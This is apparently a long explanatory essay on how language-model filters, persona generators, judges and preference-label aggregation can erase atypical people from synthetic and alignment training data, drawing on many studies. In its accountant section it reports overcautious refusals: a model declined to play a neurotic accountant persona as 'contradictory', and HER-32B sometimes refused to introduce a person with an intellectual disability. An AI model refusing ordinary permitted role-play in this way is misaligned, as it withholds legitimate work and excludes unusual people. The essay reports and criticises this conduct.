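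| *The Chameleon's Limit* | Is the profile complete and consistent? (human reviewers) | Criteria in an appendix | 43% | No single survey | Some examples |

The wording of the prompt matters because "consistent", "plausible" and "typical" are different standards. The grandmother is consistent and plausible but not typical, and a model that relies on stereotypes may confuse the three. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which creates scenarios for training AI agents to respect privacy, sets a better example. Its pipeline generates more profiles and scenarios than it needs, then removes some using fixed rules and an LLM judge. Because the code and prompts are public, anyone can run the same filter on a list of unusual people and see which ones it rejects.

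Publishing the rejected profiles as well would have few drawbacks. PersonaFactory's would increase the size of its bank by less than 5% and raise little privacy concern, since they don't describe real people. PERSONA's may repeat a real respondent's answers, but those answers are already in the public microdata.

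## What language models treat as a typical person

A language model that screens profiles compares them with what it has learned about people. Developers have published very little about which profiles these models reject, so most of the evidence about what the models treat as typical comes from other tasks. A few of these tasks are close to filtering, such as refusing to play a persona or scoring a real person's answers. In most studies, though, models write descriptions of people or imitate them, which is only indirect evidence of what they would reject.

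### The accountant a model refused to play

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, eight models played the 1,144 personas that had passed human review. One task was to write a self-introduction of a few paragraphs. A model refused to do this for an accountant, citing "contradictory elements" in the profile. It wrote that having no education conflicts with being an accountant, and that high neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset) combined with low agreeableness suggested "emotional volatility that might not align with a stable accounting career".

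The model was wrong to object to the accountant's personality. Neurotic, disagreeable accountants exist, and the reviewers had kept such profiles on purpose. Its objection to his education is more reasonable, although someone who never finished school may keep the books for a family business and call himself an accountant. The model gave both reasons at once, so it might have agreed to play an equally neurotic accountant with a degree.

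The study reports only one refusal of this kind and doesn't give a total. It also reports that HER-32B, a model trained for role-play, sometimes refused to introduce a person with an intellectual disability. HER-32B cited a policy against "dehumanizing or stereotypical depictions of vulnerable groups" and did not call the person unrealistic. But a pipeline that discards a profile whenever the model fails to write the text would still exclude these people.

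### Real census tables that a model called synthetic

*LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (Slokom, Slokom and Kante, 2026) came closer to counting false rejections, although its subject was privacy. In the study, two language models had to label 20-row tables from two US census datasets as "real" or "synthetic". About half of the tables were real, and the rest came from generators.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, classified all of the roughly 30 real tables from one of the datasets as synthetic. It classified 98% of the tables from the other dataset as real, including nearly all the synthetic ones. The dataset it rejected stores occupations and other categories as number codes, while the other uses words such as "Craft-repair", which may explain part of the difference. Its explanations for rejecting the tables mentioned a few very high incomes and a large number of different category values,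 both of which are normal in census data. The grandmother from the first section, whose income is $178,900 a year, is the sort of person who accounts for the few very high incomes in a real table.

Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected no real tables in the reported results, but it was tested on at most 30 real tables from the dataset that Llama rejected, so a false rejection rate of nearly 10% could have gone unnoticed. The models' stated confidence averaged between 82% and 99% whether they were right or wrong, so a developer could not have found the mistakes by looking for answers with low confidence.

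Each verdict in the study by Slokom and colleagues covered 20 rows rather than one person, and the study did not compare tables with more and fewer unusual people. No published study appears to have given language models a list of rare combinations of traits found in real people and counted how many the models call implausible.

### Impossible or merely improbable

To do well on such a list, a model would have to distinguish impossible people from unlikely ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested a similar distinction by measuring the probabilities that 35 base models, which have had no training as assistants, give to English and Mandarin sentences about typical, unusual and impossible events. The probabilities did not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. A filter that discards text because a model gives it a low probability would therefore tend to confuse the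 two.

Most plausibility filters instead work by prompting the model with a question, and the study deliberately did not test how well models answer questions. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) gives some reason to expect better results. It found that models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a sentence, reflect people's judgements of how plausible an event is. So a model may hold information about plausibility that does not appear in its text probabilities.

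Making language models agree with people would not solve the whole problem, because people also misjudge rare lives. For example, human reviewers removed the barista working fully remote.

### How judges score real people

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a language model gave real users' messages high marks for realism, which suggests that language models don't generally rate real people as unconvincing. They took 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with a chatbot, and hid the user's last message in each. GPT-5 wrote a replacement based on the conversation so far, and GPT-5 Mini scored both versions from 1 to 5 on how much they resembled a real user's message.

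In the 998 usable pairs, real messages averaged 4.07 and invented ones 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, tied in 24.9%, and scored lower in 11.8%. The 11.8% is not a false rejection rate, because the judge compared scores and had no pass mark.

The judge scores only style, meaning how short a message is, how informal it is, and how gradually it gives information. Jeong and colleagues' guide for human raters, who used the same scales, gives "best headphones for flights?" as an example that deserves full marks on all three. A retired manager who writes to a chatbot as she used to write to colleagues, in full sentences and with every detail, would score badly. The judge also gave lower scores for informality than people did. On 200 requests written by a model, its average scores ranged from 1.0 to 1.5, depending on how the researchers had adjusted that model, while people's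 ranged from 2.2 to 3.3.

In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's accounts of their own lives are consistent. Their system interrogates a person for 50 turns, basing each new question on earlier answers, and then repeats the opening questions. A language model looks for contradictions and checks factual claims against the web. The researchers tested 63 real people and 80 artificial personas from eight sources.

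The score for internal consistency combines C, the share of questions a person properly answers, with N, the share of later answers that do not contradict earlier ones:

internal consistency = 2CN / (C + N)

For the real people, C was 0.86 and N was 0.94, giving a combined score of 0.90. The best artificial group reached 0.81. External consistency combines the share of claims that survive checking with the share of turns that contain a checkable claim. On this measure, real people scored 0.66, and one artificial group scored higher, at 0.71. Few of the real people's claims proved false. Their score was low mainly because most personal memories cannot be checked online.

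Real people did less well when scored on contradictions alone. Their N of 0.94 means about three contradictory answers per interview, and five of the eight artificial groups scored higher, between 0.96 and 0.98. One of those five gave proper answers to only 20% of the questions, so it had few chances to contradict itself. A filter that rejected everyone with a single contradiction would probably reject most real people, and it would favour evasive personas over talkative ones.

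The evaluating model may also have wrongly counted some answers as contradictions. In one of the paper's examples, an artificial persona is "a retired school librarian" and later mentions working at an elementary school. The researchers call this a direct contradiction, but a retired librarian may well have taken a part-time job at a school. Kim and colleagues were more careful about personality and values, which they left out of the test because real people often combine traits that seem to conflict, such as being extroverted and preferring to stay at home. By that standard, the neurotic accountant should not have been refused because of his personality.

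Evidence about more recent models is limited. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to match written answers about happiness with their authors' ages. Some models did badly, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The test used only three texts and had no human raters, who might also have found it hard. It shows that a recent model can misjudge how a 17-year-old writes, but not how common the problem is.

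### Why writing people is a different test

Most other studies look at the people that models write, and their results do not translate directly into rejection rates. Suppose 3% of pensioners live with schoolchildren. A model that writes 1,000 pensioners one at a time may place none of them with schoolchildren, because it picks a likely household each time. The same model may always answer "yes" when asked whether such a pensioner could exist, which would make its false rejection rate zero. For instance, GPT-4o's invented Koreans covered only half of the population, while GPT-4 accepted most of PERSONA's profiles, including the grandmother's.

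Studies of the text a model generates can show which traits it treats as going together. If the model rejects anyone as implausible, people whose traits don't match these combinations are presumably at greater risk. The findings apply more directly to pipelines in which a model completes or repairs profiles, because the same tendencies then determine what the profiles contain.

### Incongruous personas

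Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) introduced the term "incongruous persona" in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They built each persona by pairing a group with an opinion, using Pew Research Center surveys to find opinions that were more or less common in that group. A model then wrote 50 statements from the persona's point of view. GPT-4 classified each statement as supporting either the assigned opinion or the opposite one, and its classifications closely matched those of human raters.

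The table shows the average share of statements that supported the assigned opinion, across seven models.

| Subject | Opinion common in the group | Opinion uncommon in the group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 |

The average gap is 9.7 points. When models failed, they often expressed the view they associated with the group instead of the opposite view given in the prompt. People with mixed views are not rare. Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly linked to the other side.

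These errors by the writing model could cause a later filter to remove a larger share of the data for incongruous personas, even if the filter treated every persona alike. If a pipeline discarded every political statement that conflicted with the persona's profile, it would lose 24.1% of the statements written for incongruous personas and 7.5% of the others.

The models date from 2023. The best of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had practically no gap for race or gender, but its score for politics fell from 100% to 83.5%. Its writing was also the least varied, reliably expressing the assigned opinion but in much the same way each time.

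### What models add to a description

Many pipelines for generating personas take a few traits from official data and have a model write the rest. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens as the model writes more of the persona. They drew 1,000 people for each US state from census data on age, sex, race and state. Models then added measurable facts such as income, added both measurable facts and subjective traits such as political views, or, in the fullest version, wrote a free description. They had models vote as each persona in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and compared the results with the real ones.

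The more the models had written, the further the votes drifted from reality and towards the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free descriptions and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state in 2024. The drift appeared with all six models, and also for 2016 and 2020, whose results were presumably in the training data. It does not measure the descriptions alone, because the votes also depend on how a model interprets a persona.

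The descriptions also became more cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and Li and colleagues noticed a lack of words about hardship. This could matter for a filter, because hardship often explains an unusual life. For example, a pensioner may be raising her grandchildren because their mother is ill. If the writing model leaves out the illness, the profile describes an unusual household without explaining it, and a judge has less reason to accept the profile.

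In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared invented people with real ones more directly. They asked 126 Americans six questions on topics such as their values, skills and average day. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing people with matching demographic traits, which produced 1,512 personas.

Real people of every race mostly used words such as "work", "people", "time" and "try". The models' most distinctive words for minority personas included "heritage", "resilience", "vibrant" and, for Hispanic personas, "abuela" (grandmother). This happened even when the prompt also gave the person's job, age and relationship status. The models' personas were also more positive. On one measure of sentiment, their Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for the real Hispanic participants.

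Some of the difference probably comes from the set-up. The prompts told the models the person's race, while the survey asked people to describe themselves without reminding them of it. The participants also earned $5 for up to half an hour's work and may not have polished their answers. Still, a judge with the same expectations could find a real Hispanic woman's account of her working day less convincing than an invented one full of heritage and family recipes.

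Models can also differ in what they treat as typical. In *The Personality Trap*, researchers gave five models the answers to 826 personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the person behind each. The questionnaires were simulated, based on a group of young people of whom 79% were women, but the models received only the answers. The table shows the people two OpenAI models generated.

| Share of invented people | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
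|---|---|---|
| Women | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Non-binary people | 0.1% | 29.2% |
| White people | 88.6% | 99.0% |
| Agnostics | 91.1% | 84.7% |
| Political conservatives | 0% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 both invented almost no conservatives and few people with a religion, but they differed widely on gender. The researchers changed the questionnaires to give everyone the highest score for psychoticism, a trait that includes hostility and disregard for convention. GPT-4o's share of non-binary people rose from 29.2% to 88.8%, while GPT-3.5's stayed below 1%. A developer who replaces one judge model with another may therefore change which people seem odd, even with the same prompt.

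### Persona collapse

Even if a pipeline keeps every unusual profile, variety can disappear when a model plays the personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* uses the term "persona collapse" for cases where a model receives many different personas but produces a population less varied than real people. The study tested for this mainly with a personality questionnaire of 44 statements, which each persona rated from 1 to 5. If each statement is one dimension, a persona's 44 ratings form a point in a 44-dimensional space. The researchers compared the models' points with those of 2,058 Americans in three ways.

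Coverage measures how much of the range of real people the personas reach. The researchers draw a sphere around each real person, just large enough to reach a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours among the other real people. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one persona. The measure is rather lenient about atypical people, because someone with few similar neighbours gets a larger sphere, and a persona can more easily fall inside it.

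Uniformity measures whether the personas clump together:

H = U / (U + W)

Here U is the total distance from each of a set of random points to its nearest persona, and W is the total distance from each of an equal number of personas to the nearest other persona. If the personas are scattered at random, the two totals are about equal and H is about 0.5. If they form tight clumps, W is small, many of the random points fall into empty space, and H approaches 1.

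Complexity is an estimate of the number of independent ways in which the personas differ. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2 to the power of d in d dimensions. The researchers estimate d around each persona from the distances to its neighbours.

The table gives results for some of the models. The last column shows how closely the order of the personas' trait scores matched the levels the researchers assigned, with 1 as a perfect match.

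| | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity | Match with assigned traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 |

Most of the models gave answers that clustered near the middle of the human range and left its edges empty. CoSER-Llama-8B, trained on literary characters, answered "3" to 83.7% of the statements. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers were evenly spread and more complex than people's, but they lay almost entirely outside the human range. A developer who looked only at uniformity and complexity might have chosen it as the best model. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely improved coverage or complexity.

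Models that followed their instructions closely tended to exaggerate the assigned traits. The researchers compared personas assigned a high level of a trait with those assigned a low level, and divided the difference between their average scores by the spread within each group. For Qwen3-32B, this gave 13.7. The researchers note that psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge", but that standard comes from comparisons between ordinary groups, not between people chosen for having opposite personalities. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds on a trait differ by about 4, so Qwen3-32B's figure is still more than three times as large.

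The personas may have caused some of the clustering, because each had only a low, neutral or high level of every personality trait. But when the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the same 2,058 Americans, its answers again formed separate clusters, while the real people's answers spread evenly. The study tested mostly open models of moderate size and none of the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the strongest current models may do better.

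The results also varied by task. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most collapsed model on the personality test, gave the most complex answers to questions about moral dilemmas. In written self-introductions, the models mentioned gender in 89% of cases and country in 86%, but age in only 30% and social class in 23%. These counts come from a keyword search, which may have missed indirect hints. But an unusual combination of traits disappears if the text leaves one of them out, so a woman raising two schoolchildren at an unusual age reads as an ordinary parent if her age is missing.

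Jeong and colleagues found a similar conflict between imitating users in general and imitating one specific user. They identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes users from assistants and strengthened it while the model played a user. This made the model's messages more like those of real users. But when a judge ranked four versions of each conversation by how clearly they expressed a feature of the assigned profile, the most strongly adjusted version came last in about 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

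### Judging people by resemblance

Many of these results fit a habit that psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. People who use it judge how likely something is by how well it matches the distinctive traits of a group, and they neglect how common those traits are. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, define a trait's representativeness as a ratio:

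representativeness = share of the group with the trait / share of a comparison group with the trait

Red hair, for example, seems typically Irish because it is more than five times as common among people of Irish descent (about 10%) as among people worldwide (less than 2%). Yet about 90% of people of Irish descent don't have it.

*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave three early chatbot models a classic test of stereotyping. It described a shy, withdrawn but helpful man called Steve and asked how likely he was to have each of five jobs. All three models rated librarian as the most likely. The study argues that the five jobs should be equally likely, which is not quite right, because some jobs employ far more people than others and shyness may be more common in some of them.

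Suppose a town has 100 librarians, 60 of whom are shy, and 2,000 salespeople, 400 of whom are shy. Shyness is three times as common among the librarians, but a shy person from these two groups is more than six times as likely to be a salesperson as a librarian. A filter that relied on resemblance to a stereotype would accept the 60 shy librarians and might reject the 400 shy salespeople as implausible, even though shy salespeople are not rare.

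Jeoung and colleagues tested for exaggeration with questions from a long-running US election survey, in which people place themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7. They asked six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, where Democrats and Republicans stand. If a model starts from a real difference and stretches it, its guess for the group with the higher average follows

guess = (1 + γ) × group's true average − γ × other group's true average

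where γ is the amount of stretching. If Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3, a γ of 0.5 gives a guess of 6 for Republicans. The same amount of stretching in the other direction puts Democrats at 2, which doubles the gap between the parties.

The models exaggerated the parties' positions compared with both the real answers and human respondents' guesses. They usually got the direction right, which makes the exaggeration hard to notice. A judge may be right that accountants are calmer than other people on average and still be wrong to doubt an accountant who isn't calm.

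Jeoung and colleagues also tried prompts that explained the heuristic, asked for reasons, or had the model revise its first answer. These prompts reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it. A developer could put the same explanation into a plausibility filter's prompt, though the study tested it only on guesses about whole political parties, not on decisions about individuals.

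## What filtered data does to alignment training

Alignment training steers a model towards behaving as its developers and users want. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on preference data to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In some pipelines, language models, rather than people, choose the better answers.

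If a filter rejects the grandmother's profile, the training data contains fewer of the questions she might ask, such as how her pension affects the support she can claim for her grandchildren. It also contains fewer choices made from her point of view, so the reward model learns less about what suits her. If the finished chatbot then writes or judges the next set of personas, these gaps can grow from one model to the next.

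A single filtering pass may do little harm. In a dataset the size of PERSONA, a group that makes up 1% of users would have about 16 of the 1,586 personas. The filter in the first section's example, which keeps 60% of the group and 95% of everyone else, would leave about ten. The effect depends on what the prompts reveal about the user. If they mention the grandchildren, the reward model can learn separately what suits such users, and it may learn nearly as much from ten personas as from 16. If they don't, it learns one set of preferences for everyone, and the group's influence shrinks roughly in line with its share of the personas.

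### Filtering over several rounds

Suppose a developer trains a model on the accepted profiles, uses it to generate new ones, and puts those through the same filter. Each round multiplies a type's share by its keep rate k(x) again, so after T rounds

p_T(x) = p_0(x)k(x)^T / Z_T

where p_0(x) is the starting share and Z_T makes the shares add up to one. For the group in the example, the odds that a profile belongs to it after five rounds are

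(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.60 / 0.95)^5 ≈ 0.001

The group has fallen from 1% of the data to about 0.1%. The filter's overall keep rate has risen from 94.65% to almost 95%, because fewer members of the group are left to reject. A developer who watched only the keep rate might conclude that the generator was improving.

The formula assumes that each new model reproduces the accepted data exactly, that the filter never changes, and that every member of the group has a 60% chance of being accepted in every round. If the judge instead gives each type of profile the same verdict every time, the whole loss happens in the first round, because the next model no longer produces the rejected types. The group then stays at about 0.63%. Real pipelines probably fall in between, since a judge's verdicts are partly random and models don't copy their training data exactly.

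Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a similar loop. Their main example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user enlarge a favourite. The enlarged pictures can then end up in the training data of later models. In the mathematical version, a user sees K candidates and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a score for how much people like x. If K is very large, one round of choosing and retraining gives

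p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x)e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p_t)

This is the repeated-filtering formula with e^r(x) in place of k(x). Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round, and that it rises faster when the candidates' scores vary more. In the long run, only the highest-scoring kind of data remains. They also show that t rounds have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model. Repeated filtering therefore acts as alignment training, even if the developer only means to clean the data.

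The proofs assume that the score has an upper limit and never changes, and that each new model can learn any distribution perfectly. Ferbach and colleagues also ran an experiment without the guarantee of perfect learning, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500 for retraining. When the score was the probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

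They then scored images by a classifier's confidence in its prediction, whichever class it predicted. This score was not designed to favour any class, but the classes still became more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A judge that selects profiles only for realism could have the same effect on groups of people if it recognises some groups as realistic more easily than others.

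### How real data limits the loss

When Ferbach and colleagues mixed real images into every round, so that only a third of the training data was synthetic, the ten classes stayed roughly equal. The average score still rose at first, then levelled off. The mixture works because real data sets a minimum for each group's share of the training data. If half the data in each round describes real people, and 1% of them belong to a group, that group makes up at least 0.5% of the total, however strictly the other half is filtered.

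The table applies this to the group that starts at 1% and has a 60% chance of passing each round, compared with 95% for everyone else.

| Training data in each round | Group's share after five rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered output only | 0.10% | 0% |
| 10% fresh real data, 90% filtered output | 0.28% | 0.23% |
| 50% fresh real data that passed the same filter, 50% filtered output | 0.47% | 0.46% |
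| All earlier data, plus an equal batch of filtered output each round | 0.57% | Falls slowly towards 0% |
| 50% fresh real data, 50% filtered output | 0.73% | 0.73% |

Real data helps much less if it goes through the filter too. Keeping all earlier data slows the decline, but the original real records make up less and less of the total. After 100 rounds, the group would fall to about 0.2%.

Later studies relax some of the assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change along with the model, and again treats real data as a stabiliser. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies deliberate manipulation of the selection. Real data brought the output closer to the real distribution there too, but a limited amount was not enough.

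### Model collapse with and without a filter

Rare groups can disappear even without filtering. If a model generates 100 records, a group that makes up 1% of its output has a 37% chance of not appearing. If that happens, the next model, trained only on those records, will have no examples of the group to learn from. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the gradual decline of models trained on their own output. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which models lose information about the tails of the distribution, and a late stage, in which their output becomes narrow and uniform.

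*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that, in simple linear models, prediction error keeps growing if each round's synthetic data replaces the previous data, but stays below a fixed limit if synthetic data accumulates alongside the original real data. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers use the term "model collapse" in conflicting ways, points out that the limit holds even though the proportion of real data falls towards zero. This is less reassuring for atypical people, because a model can have a low average error and still be wrong about one person in 1,000.

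Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, tested the effect of adding a filter to the loop. In one simulation, the data formed clusters of unequal size, and the filter kept the records closest to a fixed reference. The table shows the smallest cluster's share of the data after 200 rounds.

| Records per round | Data accumulates, no filter | Data accumulates, with filter | New data replaces old, no filter | New data replaces old, with filter |
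|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.9% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 21.2% | 16.9% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 500 | 24.3% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 1.2% |

When new data replaced old data, generating more records protected the small cluster only if there was no filter. When new data was added to old data, the cluster survived the filter, though the data as a whole covered a much narrower range than before. Qiao and colleagues conclude that a filter with a narrow reference can "confuse rare but valid modes with low-quality generations", where a mode is a cluster of similar examples.

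Qiao and colleagues divided real images unevenly among ten sites, to imitate hospitals or banks that can't share records, and ran ten rounds of generating, selecting and retraining. On CIFAR-10, keeping the images nearest to the average of a site's own images gave a recall (the share of the real variety covered) of 0.35, against 0.48 for choosing images at random. On photographs of faces, the same filter did better than random choice, with 0.46 against 0.28. They think this is because faces are so alike in structure that even a skewed average is a useful reference. A filter that combined scores from all ten sites did best, with 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on faces.

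These filters discarded three of every four candidates, while PERSONA's check removed about one in 12, so a plausibility filter would probably cause a slower loss. The comparison between references may apply better to plausibility filters, because a judge that learned about people from a narrow range of text resembles a site that checks everything against its own images.

### Majority votes and agreement filters

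Preference data can lose minority views even if filtering removes no personas. Several annotators often compare the same pair of answers, and developers reduce their votes to one label. Some developers also drop pairs on which the annotators disagree. Like a plausibility filter, this agreement filter removes what is uncommon, although it selects for agreement rather than realism.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B, and five random annotators vote on each of many similar pairs.

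| How the developer produces labels | Pairs kept | Labels that favour B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every individual vote | 100% | 20% |
| Take the majority vote | 100% | 5.8% |
| Take the majority vote if at least four agree | 74% | 0.9% |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 33% | 0.1% |

In the last two rows, the labels almost never reflect a preference that one person in five holds. A group that makes up 1% of annotators would have a majority on only about one panel in 100,000, so its preferences could hardly ever decide a label.

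But if everyone prefers A and the votes for B are careless mistakes, the same steps raise the labels' accuracy from 80% to more than 99%. The developer cannot tell from the votes alone which case applies. As with a rare record in a census, the developer needs other evidence, such as whether the same people keep choosing B.

Training on every vote doesn't fully protect a minority either. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a group of annotators in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A standard reward model trained on their votes scores direct answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. RLHF then multiplies the odds of a direct answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model used both styles equally often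 and β is 0.1, the trained model gives direct answers about 98% of the time, and the 40% of annotators who prefer caveats get them in only about 2% of answers.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), which includes a benchmark for reward models, used an agreement filter that removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better answer. The annotators were a small group of PhD students following written criteria, so many of their disagreements may have been about how to apply the criteria rather than what people value.

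*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or merely offensive. Models trained on the majority's label were overconfident about the posts on which annotators disagreed. The study hypothesizes that reward models may have the same problem. It also notes that a two-to-one split can mean that one annotator misread the post.

LLM judges may not be a good substitute for annotators in such cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared judges' scores for open-ended answers with average human scores. The correlation was 0.305 overall and as low as 0.10 among some of the most disputed answers. An average is also a worse measure of what people want when they disagree, so some of this drop would occur even with a good judge.

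Some disagreement is noise. In PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, some people rated an identical answer twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in which the two ratings differed by 15 to 90 points. The study searched for large differences, so this number doesn't show how often people are inconsistent. Still, no filter should treat both ratings in these pairs as firm preferences.

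*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) makes a stronger case for filtering. Its pipeline uses two reward models to check existing preference labels, keeping a label if both models agree with it and reversing it if both disagree with it. Human reviewers agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. When an older reward model checked the labels alone, they agreed with only 69% and 57%. Most of the reversed labels therefore seem to have been mistakes. The remaining 8% could include genuine minority preferences, and reversing one of these does more harm than deleting it, because the data then records the opposite of what the annotator preferred.

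A developer can also use disagreement to find minority preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only those of a minority group's preference pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the group. The filter kept a third to a half of the data, and training reportedly became 1.7 to 2.8 times as data-efficient. The disputed pairs, which an agreement filter would probably remove, were the most useful for learning the group's preferences, though they must also have contained a larger share of mistakes than the rest.

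### A preference for familiar text

Annotators can also favour the usual kind of answer without disagreeing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the score that an answer y to a prompt x receives as

r(x, y) = true usefulness + α log π(y | x) + noise

where π(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives to the answer. If α is above zero, people reward familiar wording even when it makes an answer no more useful.

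The estimates of α, the strength of raters' preference for more probable text, come from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people still tended to rate the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability as more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Some of the effect may not be bias, because familiar wording may also be easier to read, which is a real advantage that correctness ratings don't measure.

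In theory, even a small bias matters when many answers are equally good. Zhang and colleagues show that RLHF then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two equally useful answers have probabilities of 90% and 10% in the base model, and γ is 2. After training, their probabilities are proportional to 0.81 and 0.01, or about 99% and 1%. The exponent works like the number of rounds in repeated filtering. A plausibility filter and the annotators' bias could therefore add to each other. For example, the filter could remove most of the pensioners with schoolchildren, and the annotators could then prefer advice that suits ordinary pensioners. No one has measured the two together, and typical wording is not the same as advice for typical people, since an answer about an unusual household can use very familiar language.

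Unusual answers often remain in the model after alignment training. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, they kept getting the same few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers instead asked for several answers with their probabilities, the results came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. In creative writing, this kind of prompt made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Alignment training may change a model's default answers more than the information it has learned, but users who ask ordinary questions still get the default answers.

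### Judges that answer on behalf of a group

A developer who has too few annotators from a group may ask a language model to judge answers as a member of that group would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether this works in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They used 43,402 ratings in which 971 people scored how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale. 23 open models rated the same texts, with and without a prompt that named the rater's gender, age, race or education, or two of these.

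They compared each model's ratings with those of the real group, using

s = 1 − EMD / 4

where EMD (earth mover's distance) is the average number of steps by which ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Without a profile, the models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones on average, and college-educated annotators better than those with less education. They matched men and women about equally well. A developer who treats an LLM judge as a neutral annotator will therefore favour some groups.

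Naming the group improved accuracy in ten of 11 base models, and the average effect was positive for every group by race, gender and education. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests and are the kind developers normally use as judges, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. On average, profiles of White people and men made these models slightly more accurate, while profiles of Black people, Asian people and women made them less accurate. Group size alone does not explain the pattern, since accuracy rose for annotators with only a high-school education and fell for those with graduate degrees.

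The harm was greatest for offensiveness ratings. Telling an instruction-tuned judge to answer as a Black annotator lowered s by 0.074, about as much as moving 30% of its ratings one step further from those of real Black annotators. The drop was 0.087 for Black women. The average ratings in the next table, on a scale from 0 to 1, show why.

| Group | Real difference from the average annotator | Change in the judge's rating when the prompt named the group |
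|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White annotators | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian annotators | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black annotators found the texts more offensive than average, but the judges exaggerated the difference. Women hardly differed from the average, but the judges treated them as different. Models exaggerate the positions of political parties in a similar way. If such a judge provided the preference data for a group, the reward model would learn the stereotype, and the developer might believe the group was well represented.

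Occhipinti and colleagues used only English texts, with about six ratings each, so their estimates of the real distributions for small groups are rough. They also stopped at two traits because too few annotators shared more than that. An atypical person's combination usually involves more than two traits, so there may be no group of matching annotators to compare a judge with.

### What happens to unusual users

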